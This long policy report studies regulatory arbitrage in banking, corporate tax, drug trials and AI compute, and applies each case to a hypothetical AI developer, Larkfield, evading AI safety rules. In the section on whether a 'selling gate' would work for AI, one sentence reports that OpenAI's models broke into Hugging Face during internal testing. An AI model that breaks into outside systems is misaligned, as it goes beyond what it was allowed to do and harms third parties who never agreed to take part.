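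Few large banks have moved their headquarters over a rule. Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, is the clearest example of one that did. In early 2017 it turned its Danish, Finnish and Norwegian subsidiaries into branches, which left Sweden responsible for supervising almost the whole group. The Swedish government then proposed to raise the fee that banks pay into a reserve for handling bank failures. Nordea objected, and in September it announced it would move its legal seat from Stockholm to Helsinki, which it did in October 2018.

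Nordea said it was moving to Finland to have the same rules as its European competitors. Finland is the only Nordic country that uses the euro, so the move put Nordea under the European Central Bank's supervision. The company estimated it would save €1.0 billion to €1.1 billion in today's money on failure-reserve fees, deposit insurance and related items. It also said customers would notice no difference and few employees would be affected.

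Nordea, with more than €500 billion in assets, left Sweden over a fee once leaving had become largely a matter of legal paperwork. It moved to the supervision of the European Central Bank, which is a demanding supervisor. Sweden kept some power over Nordea's Swedish business. The Swedish regulator recast its extra capital charge on Swedish mortgages in a form that other EU regulators could apply to their own banks, and the EU's board for systemic risk recommended that they do so.

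HSBC, a larger bank, also considered moving its headquarters, which were in London. It announced a review in April 2015 and decided to stay in February 2016. It paid more than any other bank under a British levy on banks' worldwide balance sheets. In July 2015 the government said it would cut the levy in stages and later stop charging it on foreign operations, though it also added a surcharge on bank profits. As with California's SB 1047, outsiders can't tell whether the threat of departure led to the concession.

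### When supervisors cooperate over only part of a bank

Governments that worry about regulatory arbitrage often agree to supervise banks together. Supervisors from two countries may share information, inspect a bank jointly or plan for its failure, which makes it harder for the bank to hide risks in either country. But large banks operate in many countries, and the agreements typically cover only about a quarter of an affected banking group's operations.

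In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage*, Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner collected 268 cooperation agreements between bank supervisors and found that banking groups moved both lending and risk into subsidiaries in countries that the agreements left out. For example, if the Spanish supervisor signs an agreement with Mexico's but not Poland's, a Spanish bank with subsidiaries in both countries has a reason to do more of its risky business in Poland. Beck and colleagues estimate that this arbitrage distorts a country's foreign lending by 21 per cent on average.

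Two countries are more likely to have a cooperation agreement when their banking systems strongly affect each other, and less likely when the countries are very different, according to the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research group at the London School of Economics. Cooperation may therefore be hardest to get between countries whose rules differ most, where a bank would gain most from moving activity.

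Banking activity that moves to a country not covered by supervisory cooperation isn't necessarily bad for that country. A companion paper, *Supervisory arbitrage and real effects* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), examined large loans that groups of banks made jointly between 1995 and 2020, comparing loans to the same firm in the same year from different lenders. A subsidiary lent more and charged less when cooperation covered more of the rest of its banking group. Most of the benefit went to safer firms and existing customers, and the borrowers later invested more and earned higher profits.

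The direction of this result is more believable than its size. Taken literally, the main estimate implies that a typical increase in coverage makes a loan more than twenty times larger. The result is compatible with the finding that risk moves to the uncovered countries, despite some tension between them, because a subsidiary can lend to sound companies in this market and take its risks elsewhere. The study also suggests that partial cooperation lasts because a country that stays outside an agreement may get cheaper credit for its companies, while other countries share the cost if a bank fails.

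### What carries over to AI

A banking group can move a loan by changing which of its companies records it, while the borrower, the loan officer and the building stay where they are. Larkfield can't move a training run that way, because the run needs chips and electricity in the haven. Transfers inside a group, which were fast in Britain, should therefore be slower and rarer in AI, at least for a developer with no data centre abroad. A developer that already has sites in several countries is more like the banks Beck and colleagues studied, which shifted work between subsidiaries they already owned. If only some of those countries cooperate on safety, the developer could put its riskiest training in one of the others.

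Creditor and property rights probably matter to AI developers too, perhaps more than to banks, because a developer can't easily retrieve a building full of chips from a country that turns hostile, whereas a bank can stop renewing its loans there. A haven would therefore have to offer secure ownership and dependable courts as well as lax AI regulation, which excludes many places.

Displacement doesn't face these obstacles. The foreign branches were already in London with staff and customers, and borrowers could use a loan from one bank as well as a loan from another. An AI rival would need spare compute and a model nearly as good as Larkfield's, and few companies have both. But where such a rival exists, customers could switch to it faster than a firm can arrange a new loan. The added danger depends on how the rival uses the extra revenue. The rule loses little of its safety effect if the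 rival only serves more customers with a model it had already built, but much more if the rival spends the money on a larger and less careful training run.

The finding about legal ties applies to AI better than the British figure of one third does. That figure depends on how many foreign branches happened to be in London and how large they were, so it shouldn't be used as a forecast for AI. A safety standard for every model sold in a country resembles a limit on mortgages, because it gives foreign developers no advantage. But a training rule that binds only domestic developers, while foreign ones sell freely in the same market, would recreate the branch loophole.

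## Do tax havens attract real activity or only profits on paper?

When a bank moved a loan from its British subsidiary's books to its branch's, hardly anything changed except which rule applied. Multinational companies do something similar with their profits, on a much larger scale. Factories and staff move far less readily than profits, but they do respond to tax. Some of the best evidence of this comes from cases where a government blocked a way of shifting profits on paper.

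### How a profit moves without its factory

Suppose a drug company makes and sells a medicine in a country that taxes profits at 25 per cent. It sets up a subsidiary in a tax haven, where the rate is 5 per cent, and transfers the patent to it. The parent company then pays the subsidiary a royalty of $50 million a year to keep making the medicine. The royalty lowers the parent's taxable profit at home and counts as income for the subsidiary.

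| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100m | $100m |
| Wages, materials and other costs | $40m | $40m |
| Royalty paid to the subsidiary | none | $50m |
| Profit at home, taxed at 25 per cent | $60m | $10m |
| Profit in the tax haven, taxed at 5 per cent | none | $50m |
| Total tax | $15m | $5m |

The group earns $60 million either way, but its tax bill falls by two thirds. The researchers, factory and customers stay where they were, and the subsidiary may need little more than an address and a few directors.

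Tax authorities can challenge the size of the royalty, because the arm's-length principle requires companies in the same group to charge each other what unrelated companies would. This works fairly well for coffee or steel, which have market prices, but nobody else sells a licence to the same patent, so there is no market price to compare the royalty with. Companies can also shift profits by mispricing the goods their subsidiaries sell to each other, or by having a subsidiary in a high-tax country borrow from one in a tax haven and pay it interest.

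### How much profit moves

Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2022), in *The Missing Profits of Nations*, estimated how much profit multinationals shift to tax havens, using 2015 statistics that separate foreign-owned companies from local ones. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies made $8 of pre-tax profit for every $1 they paid in wages, while local companies made about 68 cents. In Britain, foreign-owned companies made less than local ones, 26 pence for every £1 of wages compared with 48 pence.

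Tørsløv and colleagues assume that without profit shifting, foreign-owned companies in a tax haven would make the same profit per dollar of wages as local ones. On that assumption, about $7.32 of every $8 in profit that foreign-owned companies report in Ireland is shifted. The excess across 41 tax havens totals $616 billion, which is 36 per cent of the profits that multinationals made outside their home countries, but only about 5 per cent of all corporate profits worldwide.

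Tørsløv and colleagues calculate that foreign-owned companies having more machinery and other capital behind each worker can explain at most a tenth of the gap. Varying all their assumptions together puts their estimate of the share of profits shifted to havens between 22 and 43 per cent. They got a similar total, $646 billion, by separately adding up unusually large payments into tax havens for royalties, management services and interest. Research doesn't explain the gap either. Only 8 per cent of the research staff at American multinationals' foreign affiliates worked in tax havens in 2014, even though the list of havens includes Switzerland, Ireland, the Netherlands and Singapore.

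*Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*, a 2026 update by Gidron, Wier and Zucman, estimates that companies shifted $1,038 billion to tax havens in 2023, or 34 per cent of their foreign profits, compared with 4 per cent in 1975. The share peaked just before the American tax reform of 2018, which cut the corporate rate from 35 to 21 per cent and introduced measures against profit shifting. American companies account for the whole decline since then. They shifted more than half of their foreign profits in 2018 and 41 per cent in 2023, while the share for other countries' companies rose from 27 to 31 per cent. The timing suggests that the reform helped, although Gidron and colleagues don't claim to have shown this. The global minimum tax, which countries began to apply in 2024, came too late to affect these figures directly.

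### Did the estimates count profits twice?

Blouin and Robinson (2020), in *Double counting accounting*, argued that researchers had badly overstated profit shifting because they misread American statistics that count some income twice. Suppose an American company owns a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns a French manufacturer that earns $10 million. In one widely used series, the French manufacturer reports the $10 million and the Luxembourg company reports it again as investment income. A researcher who adds the two finds $20 million of foreign profit, half of it in a tax haven, although the group earned only $10 million, all of it in France.

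By 2016 this second kind of income made up 67 per cent of the foreign net income in that series. When Blouin and Robinson removed it from an earlier estimate by the economist Kimberly Clausing, the estimated share of American corporate tax revenue lost to profit shifting fell from 30–45 per cent to 4–8 per cent.

Tørsløv and colleagues reply that they used a different series from the same agency, one that excludes income from owning other affiliates and so doesn't count a profit twice. This seems a good answer to the main charge. But Blouin and Robinson also object to a second step, in which Tørsløv and colleagues raise several tax havens' figures for profit at American-owned companies to match the higher figures in American statistics. Without their corrections to the havens' data, the estimate falls by 18 per cent, to about 30 per cent of foreign profits.

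Studies of individual companies also tend to find less profit shifting. Blouin and Robinson cite a consensus estimate that a company reporting $1 million of profit in a country would report another $80,000 there if the country cut its tax rate from 35 to 25 per cent. Tørsløv and colleagues think such studies miss most of the profit, because the company database behind many of them has no profit figures for several important countries. Apple made €55.3 billion worldwide in 2016, but the database showed €2 billion in profits for its subsidiaries.

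In a statement to the US Senate, Blouin and Robinson (2023) said that accounting standards affect any source used to measure multinationals' income by country, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. They don't dispute that companies shift profits. Their criticism concerns income, so it doesn't apply to the figure for research staff.

### The end of Puerto Rico's tax break

For decades American companies paid almost no federal tax on the profits of their subsidiaries in Puerto Rico, in later years under Section 936 of the tax code. A drug company could develop a patent on the mainland, deduct the research costs there, and assign the patent to its Puerto Rican subsidiary, where the royalties went untaxed. The subsidiary had to earn most of its income from an active business on the island, so companies did build plants there. But the tax credits exceeded the subsidiaries' entire local wage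 bill, according to *Economic Effects of Repealing the US Possessions Corporation Tax Credit* (Suárez Serrato 2020). *Intangible Assets, Corporate Taxes and the Relocation of Pharmaceutical Establishments* (Feliciano and Chen 2021) reports that drug companies received about half of the credits and provided a fifth of the jobs.

In 1996 Congress voted to phase out the tax break over ten years. In *Unintended Consequences of Eliminating Tax Havens*, Suárez Serrato (2018) compared companies that had used it with similar companies that hadn't. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, so a gap that opened afterwards was probably due to the repeal. The former users' effective tax rate rose by roughly 5 to 6 percentage points relative to the others. Their worldwide investment fell by 10 per cent, the foreign share of that investment rose by about 12 per cent, and their employment in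 the mainland United States fell by 6.7 per cent.

Closing the Puerto Rico tax haven reduced employment on the mainland because the haven had made mainland investment cheaper. A company could build a plant in Ohio, book the profits in Puerto Rico, and pay little tax on them. Once it couldn't, some projects were no longer profitable, and others made more sense abroad. Suárez Serrato draws on a hierarchy proposed by the economist Joel Slemrod, in which companies respond to a tax with accounting while they can, and change what they produce, or where they produce it, only when accounting no longer works. In this case they had no close substitute for Puerto Rico. Garrett and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *How Elastic is the Demand for Tax Havens?*, found that companies that lost the tax break didn't expand into other tax havens.

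Plants left Puerto Rico too, but slowly. Feliciano and Chen found that the number of drug and medical-device plants there fell by 34 per cent between 1995 and 2017, and they attribute about half of the fall, or roughly one plant in six, to the repeal. Feliciano and Green (2017) estimate in *US Multinationals in Puerto Rico and the Repeal of Section 936* that manufacturing as a whole lost 18.7 to 28 per cent of its establishments.

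In Puerto Rico, profits on paper lasted better than real activity. Many companies reorganised their operations there as ordinary foreign subsidiaries, which could defer American tax but not avoid it entirely. In 2023, foreign-owned companies on the island (counting American ones as foreign) still reported profits of nearly 15 times the wages they paid, according to Gidron and colleagues.

### Limits on interest deductions

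Companies can usually deduct interest from their taxable profit, so a multinational has a reason to load its subsidiaries in high-tax countries with debt. Britain limited the deduction for large groups in 2010. If a group's net debt in Britain exceeded 75 per cent of its worldwide debt, it could no longer deduct the interest on the excess.

*Real Responses to Anti-Tax Avoidance* (Bilicka, Qi and Xing, 2021) compared groups above the 75 per cent line with groups below it, before and after the change. Relative to the others, affected groups cut their fixed assets in Britain, such as buildings and machinery, by an average of 11.4 per cent and their British workforce by 3.9 per cent over the period to 2014. Their worldwide totals didn't change significantly, which suggests that the activity moved to other countries.

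Foreign-owned groups accounted for most of this, cutting their British workforce by 11.3 per cent. British-owned groups expanded abroad but did not significantly shrink at home. Bilicka and colleagues attribute the difference to home bias, a company's tendency to keep its operations in its home country. The British groups held about 81 per cent of their assets in Britain. American multinationals, some of which had cut jobs at home after the Puerto Rican repeal, held about 57 per cent of theirs in the United States.

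*Tax Rules and Capital Reallocation* (Jamal, 2026) studied a later and more widespread limit on interest deductions, which countries adopted at different times. The limit typically caps the deduction at 30 per cent of a company's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation. Jamal followed more than 170,000 subsidiaries in forty countries from 2010 to 2021, comparing those over the limit with companies in groups with no subsidiary over it. Investment fell by about 11 per cent at the affected subsidiaries and rose by about 15 per cent at their sister companies abroad. The whole increase was in countries without the rule, and the groups' total investment held steady.

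The 11 per cent fall is in new investment. The affected subsidiaries' capital stock shrank by only about 4 per cent, so companies mostly put new projects elsewhere and kept existing ones running.

In both studies the activity went mainly to countries with high taxes, because an interest deduction is worth more where the tax rate is higher. The companies were avoiding one particular rule, and strictness in general didn't deter them. The rules still worked despite the moves. In Jamal's data the groups' reported profits rose, as governments wanted. Britain collected about a fifth more tax from the affected British-owned groups, but no significant extra amount from the foreign-owned ones.

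In groups whose countries had all adopted the limit, investment abroad didn't change, while investment at sister companies in the same country as the affected subsidiary rose by about 11 per cent. These groups may differ from others in ways that affect the result, but Jamal also found that investment abroad fell step by step as the limit covered more of a group.

### What a paper move would look like in AI

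None of these studies covers AI developers, so applying them to AI requires inference. The nearest equivalent to holding a patent in a tax haven would be for Larkfield to set up a subsidiary in the country without a frontier AI law and have it own the model weights. The subsidiary would license the weights back to the parent for a fee, while the files stayed on the same machines in Texas.

Larkfield could also make the subsidiary the developer of the next model on paper. The subsidiary would sign the contract for the Texas data centre, pay the parent for the San Francisco researchers' time, and name itself as the developer in the documents.

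Either move, like re-registering in the haven, would escape only a rule tied to where the owner or developer is incorporated, not one tied to training or sales. Lawmakers can close that gap by defining the developer as whoever controls the training, or by treating a corporate group as one company, as New York already does when it counts revenue.

Moves that exist only on paper should be easier to stop in AI than in tax. A tax authority has to decide how much of a drug's profit to attribute to the patent, and there may be no right answer. A training run happens in a particular place, though an inspector may need the developer's records to find out where.

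Escaping a safety rule on paper would do a different kind of harm from shifting profits. When a drug company shifts its profits, its home country loses tax revenue but keeps the factory. If Larkfield escaped a safety rule this way, its home country would still face the danger, because an untested model would be running in Texas and nobody would have a duty to test it. But the staff and chips would still be within reach of the country's courts, so the legislature could close the gap by amending the law.

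Closing the gap could push some real work abroad, as the Puerto Rican repeal did. The studies found that investment fell by about a tenth, but that figure is a poor forecast for AI, because a tax only reduces what a project earns, while a safety rule might delay or forbid it.

The British finding about ownership probably applies better to AI. Google DeepMind's London laboratory and OpenAI's London office both belong to American companies. If Britain regulated training strictly, operations like these would probably shrink before a British-owned developer's did. California faces less of this risk because most of the leading developers are based there, though the American companies that lost the Section 936 tax credit did cut jobs at home.

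## Why do drug trials move abroad while drug standards largely hold?

A clinical trial needs hospitals, doctors and patients, so it is harder to move than a patent, which a company can move by editing a contract. But a company can run its next trial in another country. American firms often test new drugs on people for the first time in Australia, and China now registers more trials than the United States. To sell a drug to Americans, a company still has to satisfy the American regulator, wherever it did the testing.

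A new drug needs two kinds of permission. Regulators in the country where a trial takes place decide whether the unapproved drug can be given to people, and regulators in each market decide whether the finished drug can be sold there. A company that tests in Melbourne and sells in Chicago needs Australia's permission for the trial and America's for the sale.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls both drug trials and the standards drugs must meet. Before a trial in the country, a company must submit an application describing its laboratory and animal studies, its manufacturing methods and its plan for the trial. The trial may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. A company that tests only abroad can skip this application, according to *Clinical Research*, a 2024 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. But the FDA will consider the results only if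 the trial followed its rules of good clinical practice. Testing starts with Phase I, in which a small group takes the drug, mainly to see whether it is safe. Larger trials then test whether it works, and after those the company applies to sell it.

### Europe after 2001

The European Union adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001 and gave member states until May 2004 to apply it. The directive was meant to harmonise and simplify the rules, but in Britain and Germany it replaced much lighter procedures with formal authorisation. According to the 2009 paper *The Unintended Consequences of Clinical Trials Regulations*, critics had expected drug companies to avoid the extra cost by moving trials to poorer countries outside Europe.

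*Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) compared the average number of trial applications per year in six countries in the three years before and after each country changed its law.

| Country | All trials | Companies' trials | Academic and other non-commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 587 to 744 | 433 to 479 | 153 to 260 |
| Spain | 576 to 626 | 446 to 556 | 130 to 104 |
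| Netherlands | 697 to 597 | 405 to 351 | 292 to 246 |
| Germany | 1,497 to 1,428 | about 1,300 to 1,170 | about 197 to 259 |
| France | 1,165 to 973 | 885 to 727 | 310 to 247 |
| United Kingdom (without Phase I) | 1,248 to 832 | 656 to 576 | 592 to 256 |

The number of trials in Britain fell by a third, but four fifths of the fall was in non-commercial trials. A university hospital can't usually take its trial to Spain, so most of the missing non-commercial trials probably never happened. Companies' applications fell by 12 per cent in Britain and rose by 25 per cent in Spain, which would fit some relocation within Europe. However, Hartmann found nothing in any phase of testing that looked like an exodus from the EU or a shift between its members.

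All six countries applied the same directive, so the differences between them must have other causes. Italy waived fees for academic trials and put a levy on drug companies' promotional budgets to fund independent research, while British hospitals added their own approvals. Hartmann also warns that a before-and-after comparison can't exclude unmeasured causes. The figures are better evidence that paperwork stops poorly funded trials than that companies leave to avoid strict rules.

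### Why American companies test in Australia

In Australia a company can start most trials by notifying the national regulator, which doesn't evaluate the proposal. An ethics committee at a hospital or research institute reviews both the science and the ethics. IFP, a think tank that campaigns for faster American trials, reports in *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026) that North American biotechnology firms sponsor 42 per cent of Australia's Phase I cancer trials. It is one of the few sources that try to separate the effect of speed from that of cost.

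It puts the time from choosing a drug candidate to giving the first dose at about 26.5 months in the United States and 19 in Australia. A typical small biotechnology company spends about $2 million a month and has money for about two years, so the extra 7.5 months in the United States cost it about $15 million. A Phase I trial itself costs only $1.4 million to $6.6 million in the United States and $1.2 million to $2.5 million in Australia. Australia also refunds 43.5 per cent of research spending to companies that don't yet have revenue, but on a $2 million trial that comes to $870,000, less than two weeks' spending. On these figures, speed matters far more than the price of the trial or the tax refund. But the timelines come largely from interviews with executives and investors, and they vary a great deal between drugs.

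Strict rules cause only part of the lost time. The FDA's review takes 30 days. The largest delay comes earlier, when companies prepare data on how they manufacture the drug. The FDA allows a lighter approach for Phase I, but its guidance is vague, so companies submit anything the agency might want. Australia exempts Phase I drugs from the full manufacturing standard. After the FDA's review, ethics approval and separately negotiated contracts with each hospital add roughly six months, whereas Australian hospitals use a standard contract. Companies that go to Australia therefore avoid some real requirements, but also much uncertainty and contract negotiation that don't protect patients.

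IFP says Australia has run more than 18,000 trials since 2006 with no evidence of a difference in safety. This is moderately reassuring, but serious injuries are rare in early trials everywhere, so a modest difference could go unnoticed.

In 2026 the Australian government proposed restricting the tax refund. LabOnline's *Clinical trials could be "cancelled" under controversial Budget proposals* (2026) reports that 66 per cent of the 59 companies surveyed by an industry association expected to be worse off. Many said they were considering relocating or moving trials, according to The Pharma Letter's *Australian biotechs say they will be worse off under RDTI changes* (2026). If IFP's figures are right, most of the American trials should stay in Australia for the speed. The survey can't settle this, because it covered Australian companies, which had an obvious reason to sound alarmed.

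### China's share of trials

China had 1 per cent of the world's new clinical trials in 2009 and roughly 30 per cent in 2024, according to congressional testimony by Bollyky (2026). Bollyky attributes China's appeal for first trials to low costs, fast approval and large numbers of patients who haven't had other treatment. Early trials there are three to five times faster than in the United States and cost a third to a half as much. Because these advantages occur together, the figures don't show how much of the growth in trials is due to lighter regulation.

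*From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026) separates some of the causes, using a database that links scientific papers, trials, drug sales and government policies. In 2016 China began adding innovative drugs to its national insurance list in return for price cuts, which greatly enlarged the market for them. Trials grew most in the diseases that the reform affected. The paper attributes 43 per cent of the growth in cancer trials to this reform and 24 per cent to the build-up of scientific knowledge and the movement of talent. Other government policies played a minor role.

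SCCEI, a Stanford centre that studies China's economy, reports in a brief on the same research that Chinese companies account for 88 per cent of the increase after 2015. Most of the growth was therefore new Chinese activity rather than American or European trials that had moved.

The number of drug-development programmes originating in the United States rose by about 40 per cent between 2015 and 2024, from roughly 5,000 to 7,100, even though the American share of the world's programmes fell. That share dropped from 48.2 to 37.4 per cent while China's rose from 8 to 32.3 per cent, according to a *JAMA* study summarised in Worst Pills, Best Pills' *Ethical Challenges of Developing New Drugs Overseas*. The American number still grew because the worldwide total rose from 10,417 to 18,999. Chinese rivals might have displaced some American programmes, but the falling share doesn't show that they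 did.

American officials nevertheless treat the trend as a loss and have responded by trying to make first trials easier to start in the United States. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan the US health department published in June, would clarify what manufacturing data a first trial needs, drop some animal studies, and have universities, hospitals and contractors help companies prepare their applications. The department expects that asking only for data relevant to early risks could save companies 6 to 12 months. The FDA launched a pilot of the faster procedure on 15 September (Wu, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*, 2026). It also proposes to halve the fee for some marketing applications that include a Phase I trial in the United States.

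One government is relaxing its procedure because others have faster ones, which looks like the beginning of a race to the bottom. But the FDA would still review every application, and if IFP is right about where the delays come from, much of what the plan removes never made trials safer. It's too early to tell from results whether safety will suffer. Either way, governments are competing over permission to test, and the FDA promised stricter checks on foreign trial data the same month it launched the pilot.

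### How the FDA reaches a trial in another country

The FDA can refuse to accept data from a trial in Shanghai, even though it has no power to license the trial. Goodwin's *FDA Sharpens Its Pencil and Oversight Tools on Global Clinical Trial Data* (2026) sets out the conditions for acceptance, which include approval and continuing review by an independent ethics committee and freely given, documented informed consent. The company must keep evidence that it met these conditions and let the FDA inspect the site if the agency thinks it necessary. A company that expects to sell in America therefore has a strong reason to follow American rules in a country that doesn't require them.

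Inspection is the weak point. In 2010 the health department's inspector general examined the 129 applications for drugs and biological products that the FDA had approved in fiscal 2008. More than three quarters of the trial participants had enrolled abroad. CenterWatch's *FDA Inspecting Few Overseas Sites* (2010) reports that the FDA had inspected 45 of the foreign sites (0.7 per cent), in 20 of the 72 countries involved. It had inspected 1.9 per cent of American sites, according to the inspector general.

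These percentages make the checks look somewhat weaker than they were. One application can cover hundreds of sites, and the FDA mainly inspected sites with many participants, so the inspected sites supplied more than 0.7 per cent of the foreign data. But a researcher in one of the other 52 countries could reasonably have expected never to be inspected.

More recent figures don't suggest a large change. GAO reports that FDA inspections of clinical research on drugs fell from a peak of 976 in fiscal 2017 to 537 in 2022, which officials attributed to the pandemic and a staff shortage. Between fiscal 2012 and March 2023, the FDA carried out about 8,600 of these inspections, but only 46 at trial sites in China. Numbers have since recovered. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* lists 609 inspections of the doctors who run trials, 15 of which found problems serious enough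 for official action. But this count combines American and foreign inspections, so it's unclear how much of the recovery happened abroad.

In September 2026 four senior FDA officials promised more foreign inspections, including of Phase I trials, and more publicity for the findings. They told companies to "think again" if they were relying on data from sites the FDA had been unable to inspect, according to BioSpace's *FDA raises bar for foreign site inspections as China trials surge*. They also said audits had uncovered invented participants, falsified laboratory results and concealed injuries. Inspections evidently can catch serious fraud, but they are so few that nobody knows how much fraud they miss.

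The FDA has turned down a drug partly because of where its makers tested it. Eli Lilly and its Chinese partner Innovent applied to sell sintilimab, a lung cancer drug, based on a trial conducted entirely in China. In February 2022 an FDA advisory committee voted 14 to 1 that the companies should do more testing first. In March the agency, without alleging fraud, declined to approve the drug and asked for a trial in several countries. The original trial had compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American patients were already getting a similar immunotherapy with their chemotherapy. It was also unclear whether results from Chinese patients would apply to Americans.

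The FDA evidently doesn't reject Chinese data as a matter of course. In April 2025 it approved another cancer drug, penpulimab, partly on the basis of a Phase 2 trial conducted only in China, after inspecting three of the trial's investigators there, according to Goodwin. The FDA's refusal of sintilimab didn't stop its sale in China.

### Deaths the selling gate could not prevent

In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died after doctors in Shanghai used gene editing to try to correct a mutation affecting her brain. The hospital had treated her in an investigator-initiated trial, which Chinese medical institutions could run outside the national drug regulator's usual approval process. The public didn't learn of her death until journalists from *Science* and Retraction Watch uncovered it in July 2026 (Times Higher Education, *Child's death spotlights clinical trial concerns in China*, 2026). The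 university responsible then began an investigation (Travis, *Chinese university launches probe into girl's gene-editing death*, 2026).

According to PharmaVoice, reporters soon revealed that two more patients had died in such trials, a boy with muscular dystrophy and a man in his fifties with an autoimmune disease. China had tightened its rules for some of these treatments in May, before any of the deaths became public.

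These cases show that people can take large risks in a trial long before any foreign regulator has a reason to look at it, and that outsiders may not hear about the result. They don't prove that lax regulation killed anyone. The man was already seriously ill, and participants also die in closely supervised trials, as 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger did in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. The cases also aren't examples of American trials that moved to escape the FDA.

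More encouragingly, RiboX, the company behind the man's treatment, says it reported his death to the FDA when it applied to run trials in the United States, though it never announced the death publicly. If so, the company gave the regulator information that the public didn't have because it wanted to enter the American system. American lawmakers have since asked the FDA to reject Chinese trial data unless the agency has audited the trial site in person within the previous 12 months.

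### Would a selling gate work for AI?

The history of drug trials suggests that AI laws that apply when a model is sold can influence work done abroad. If Larkfield trained its next model in the haven, a regulator in California or Europe could still demand the training records as a condition of sale, and ask to send inspectors. Inspection should be easier than for drug trials in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models and a regulator could plausibly visit all of them, whereas one FDA database lists more than 350,000 doctors and scientists who have run trials. But the haven's government would have to let the inspectors in, and the FDA has the same problem in China.

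The FDA has an advantage that an AI regulator would lack, because a drug company needs its trial results to sell the drug. If the FDA rejects the results of a badly run trial, the company has to start again. Training a model doesn't produce evidence of that kind. The regulator can test the finished model itself, which makes false records from abroad less of a problem, but a model can pass those tests even if the developer was reckless while building it. To discourage that recklessness, the law would have to make careful training a separate condition of sale.

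Even then, the timing would be a serious problem. The FDA mostly picks sites to inspect after a company has applied to sell the drug, when the research is over. A drug trial mainly puts its participants at risk, and Phase I trials keep their number small, but AI development can harm people in other countries who never agreed to take part. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, before there was anything to sell. A regulator that learned of such an attack a year later could keep the model off its market, but that would not help the victims.

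The lawmakers' proposal on Chinese trial data suggests a partial remedy. A country could refuse any model unless its inspectors had access during training. Larkfield would then have to accept supervision in the haven before it knew whether the model was worth selling, much as a drug company follows FDA rules in a trial that may well fail. But the threat of refusal would not deter a developer that never intended to sell in that country.

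## How quickly could the chips, data centres and power supply be moved?

Training a frontier model abroad requires a vast number of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city uses, and few countries have either to spare. Building a new site takes about two years even in the fastest countries. But developers are expanding so quickly that most of the compute they will use in 2030 doesn't exist yet, so the industry could relocate by building new data centres abroad, without moving existing chips.

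### Where the compute is

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing clusters. In March 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance and China about 15 per cent. The dataset includes only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, but Pilz and colleagues checked the country shares against other data and consider them reliable. *Compute Forecast*, published by Europe 2031 as part of a scenario project about Europe's future with AI, puts Europe's current share at about 5 per cent. It puts China's share at 11 per cent by power but only 5 per cent by chip performance, because Chinese chips do less work per watt.

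The five largest known data centres are all in the United States. The figures below come from *Data centers*, a database that the research group Epoch AI maintains using satellite images, permits and company statements. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, a unit based on a widely used Nvidia chip from 2022.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
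| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

The power figures are estimates, and about four in five should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For comparison, the same source puts San Diego's average power use at about 800 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

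Five frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Much of the remaining compute runs workloads such as recommendation systems and smaller companies' models.

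OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. They could leave without having to sell data centres, but they would need to find enough capacity elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training, and the rest to serve customers. A rule on training would give it a reason to move only the research and training half, which was equivalent to roughly 870,000 H100s. If Europe had 5 per cent of the roughly 16 million H100 equivalents then operating worldwide, it had about 800,000, fewer than OpenAI would have needed.

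### What a frontier data centre needs

Chips and the equipment around them make up about 80 per cent of the cost of building an AI data centre, according to Bank of America research cited in *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). They cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land or labour in the haven would save Larkfield little. Almost all the world's AI computing power comes from one chip manufacturer in Taiwan (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026), so Larkfield would be in the same queue for chips whether it built in Texas or in the haven.

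The site also needs a large and steady supply of electricity, from the grid or its own generators. A grid connection may require new transmission lines and large transformers, for which North American buyers now wait more than two years on average. Nearly all the electricity turns into heat, and cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the power the chips use. During training the chips constantly exchange results, so they need very fast cables between them, and the site needs fibre links to customers and other data centres. The site also needs permits for the building, the power supply and often the exhaust from gas turbines.

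Larkfield could in principle unplug its Texas chips and ship them to a building that was ready for them. Moving the hardware would be easier than absorbing the lost revenue while it was offline. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW data centre with recent Nvidia chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. At that rate, a 1,000 MW site that was offline for three months would lose about $6 billion.

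### How long building takes

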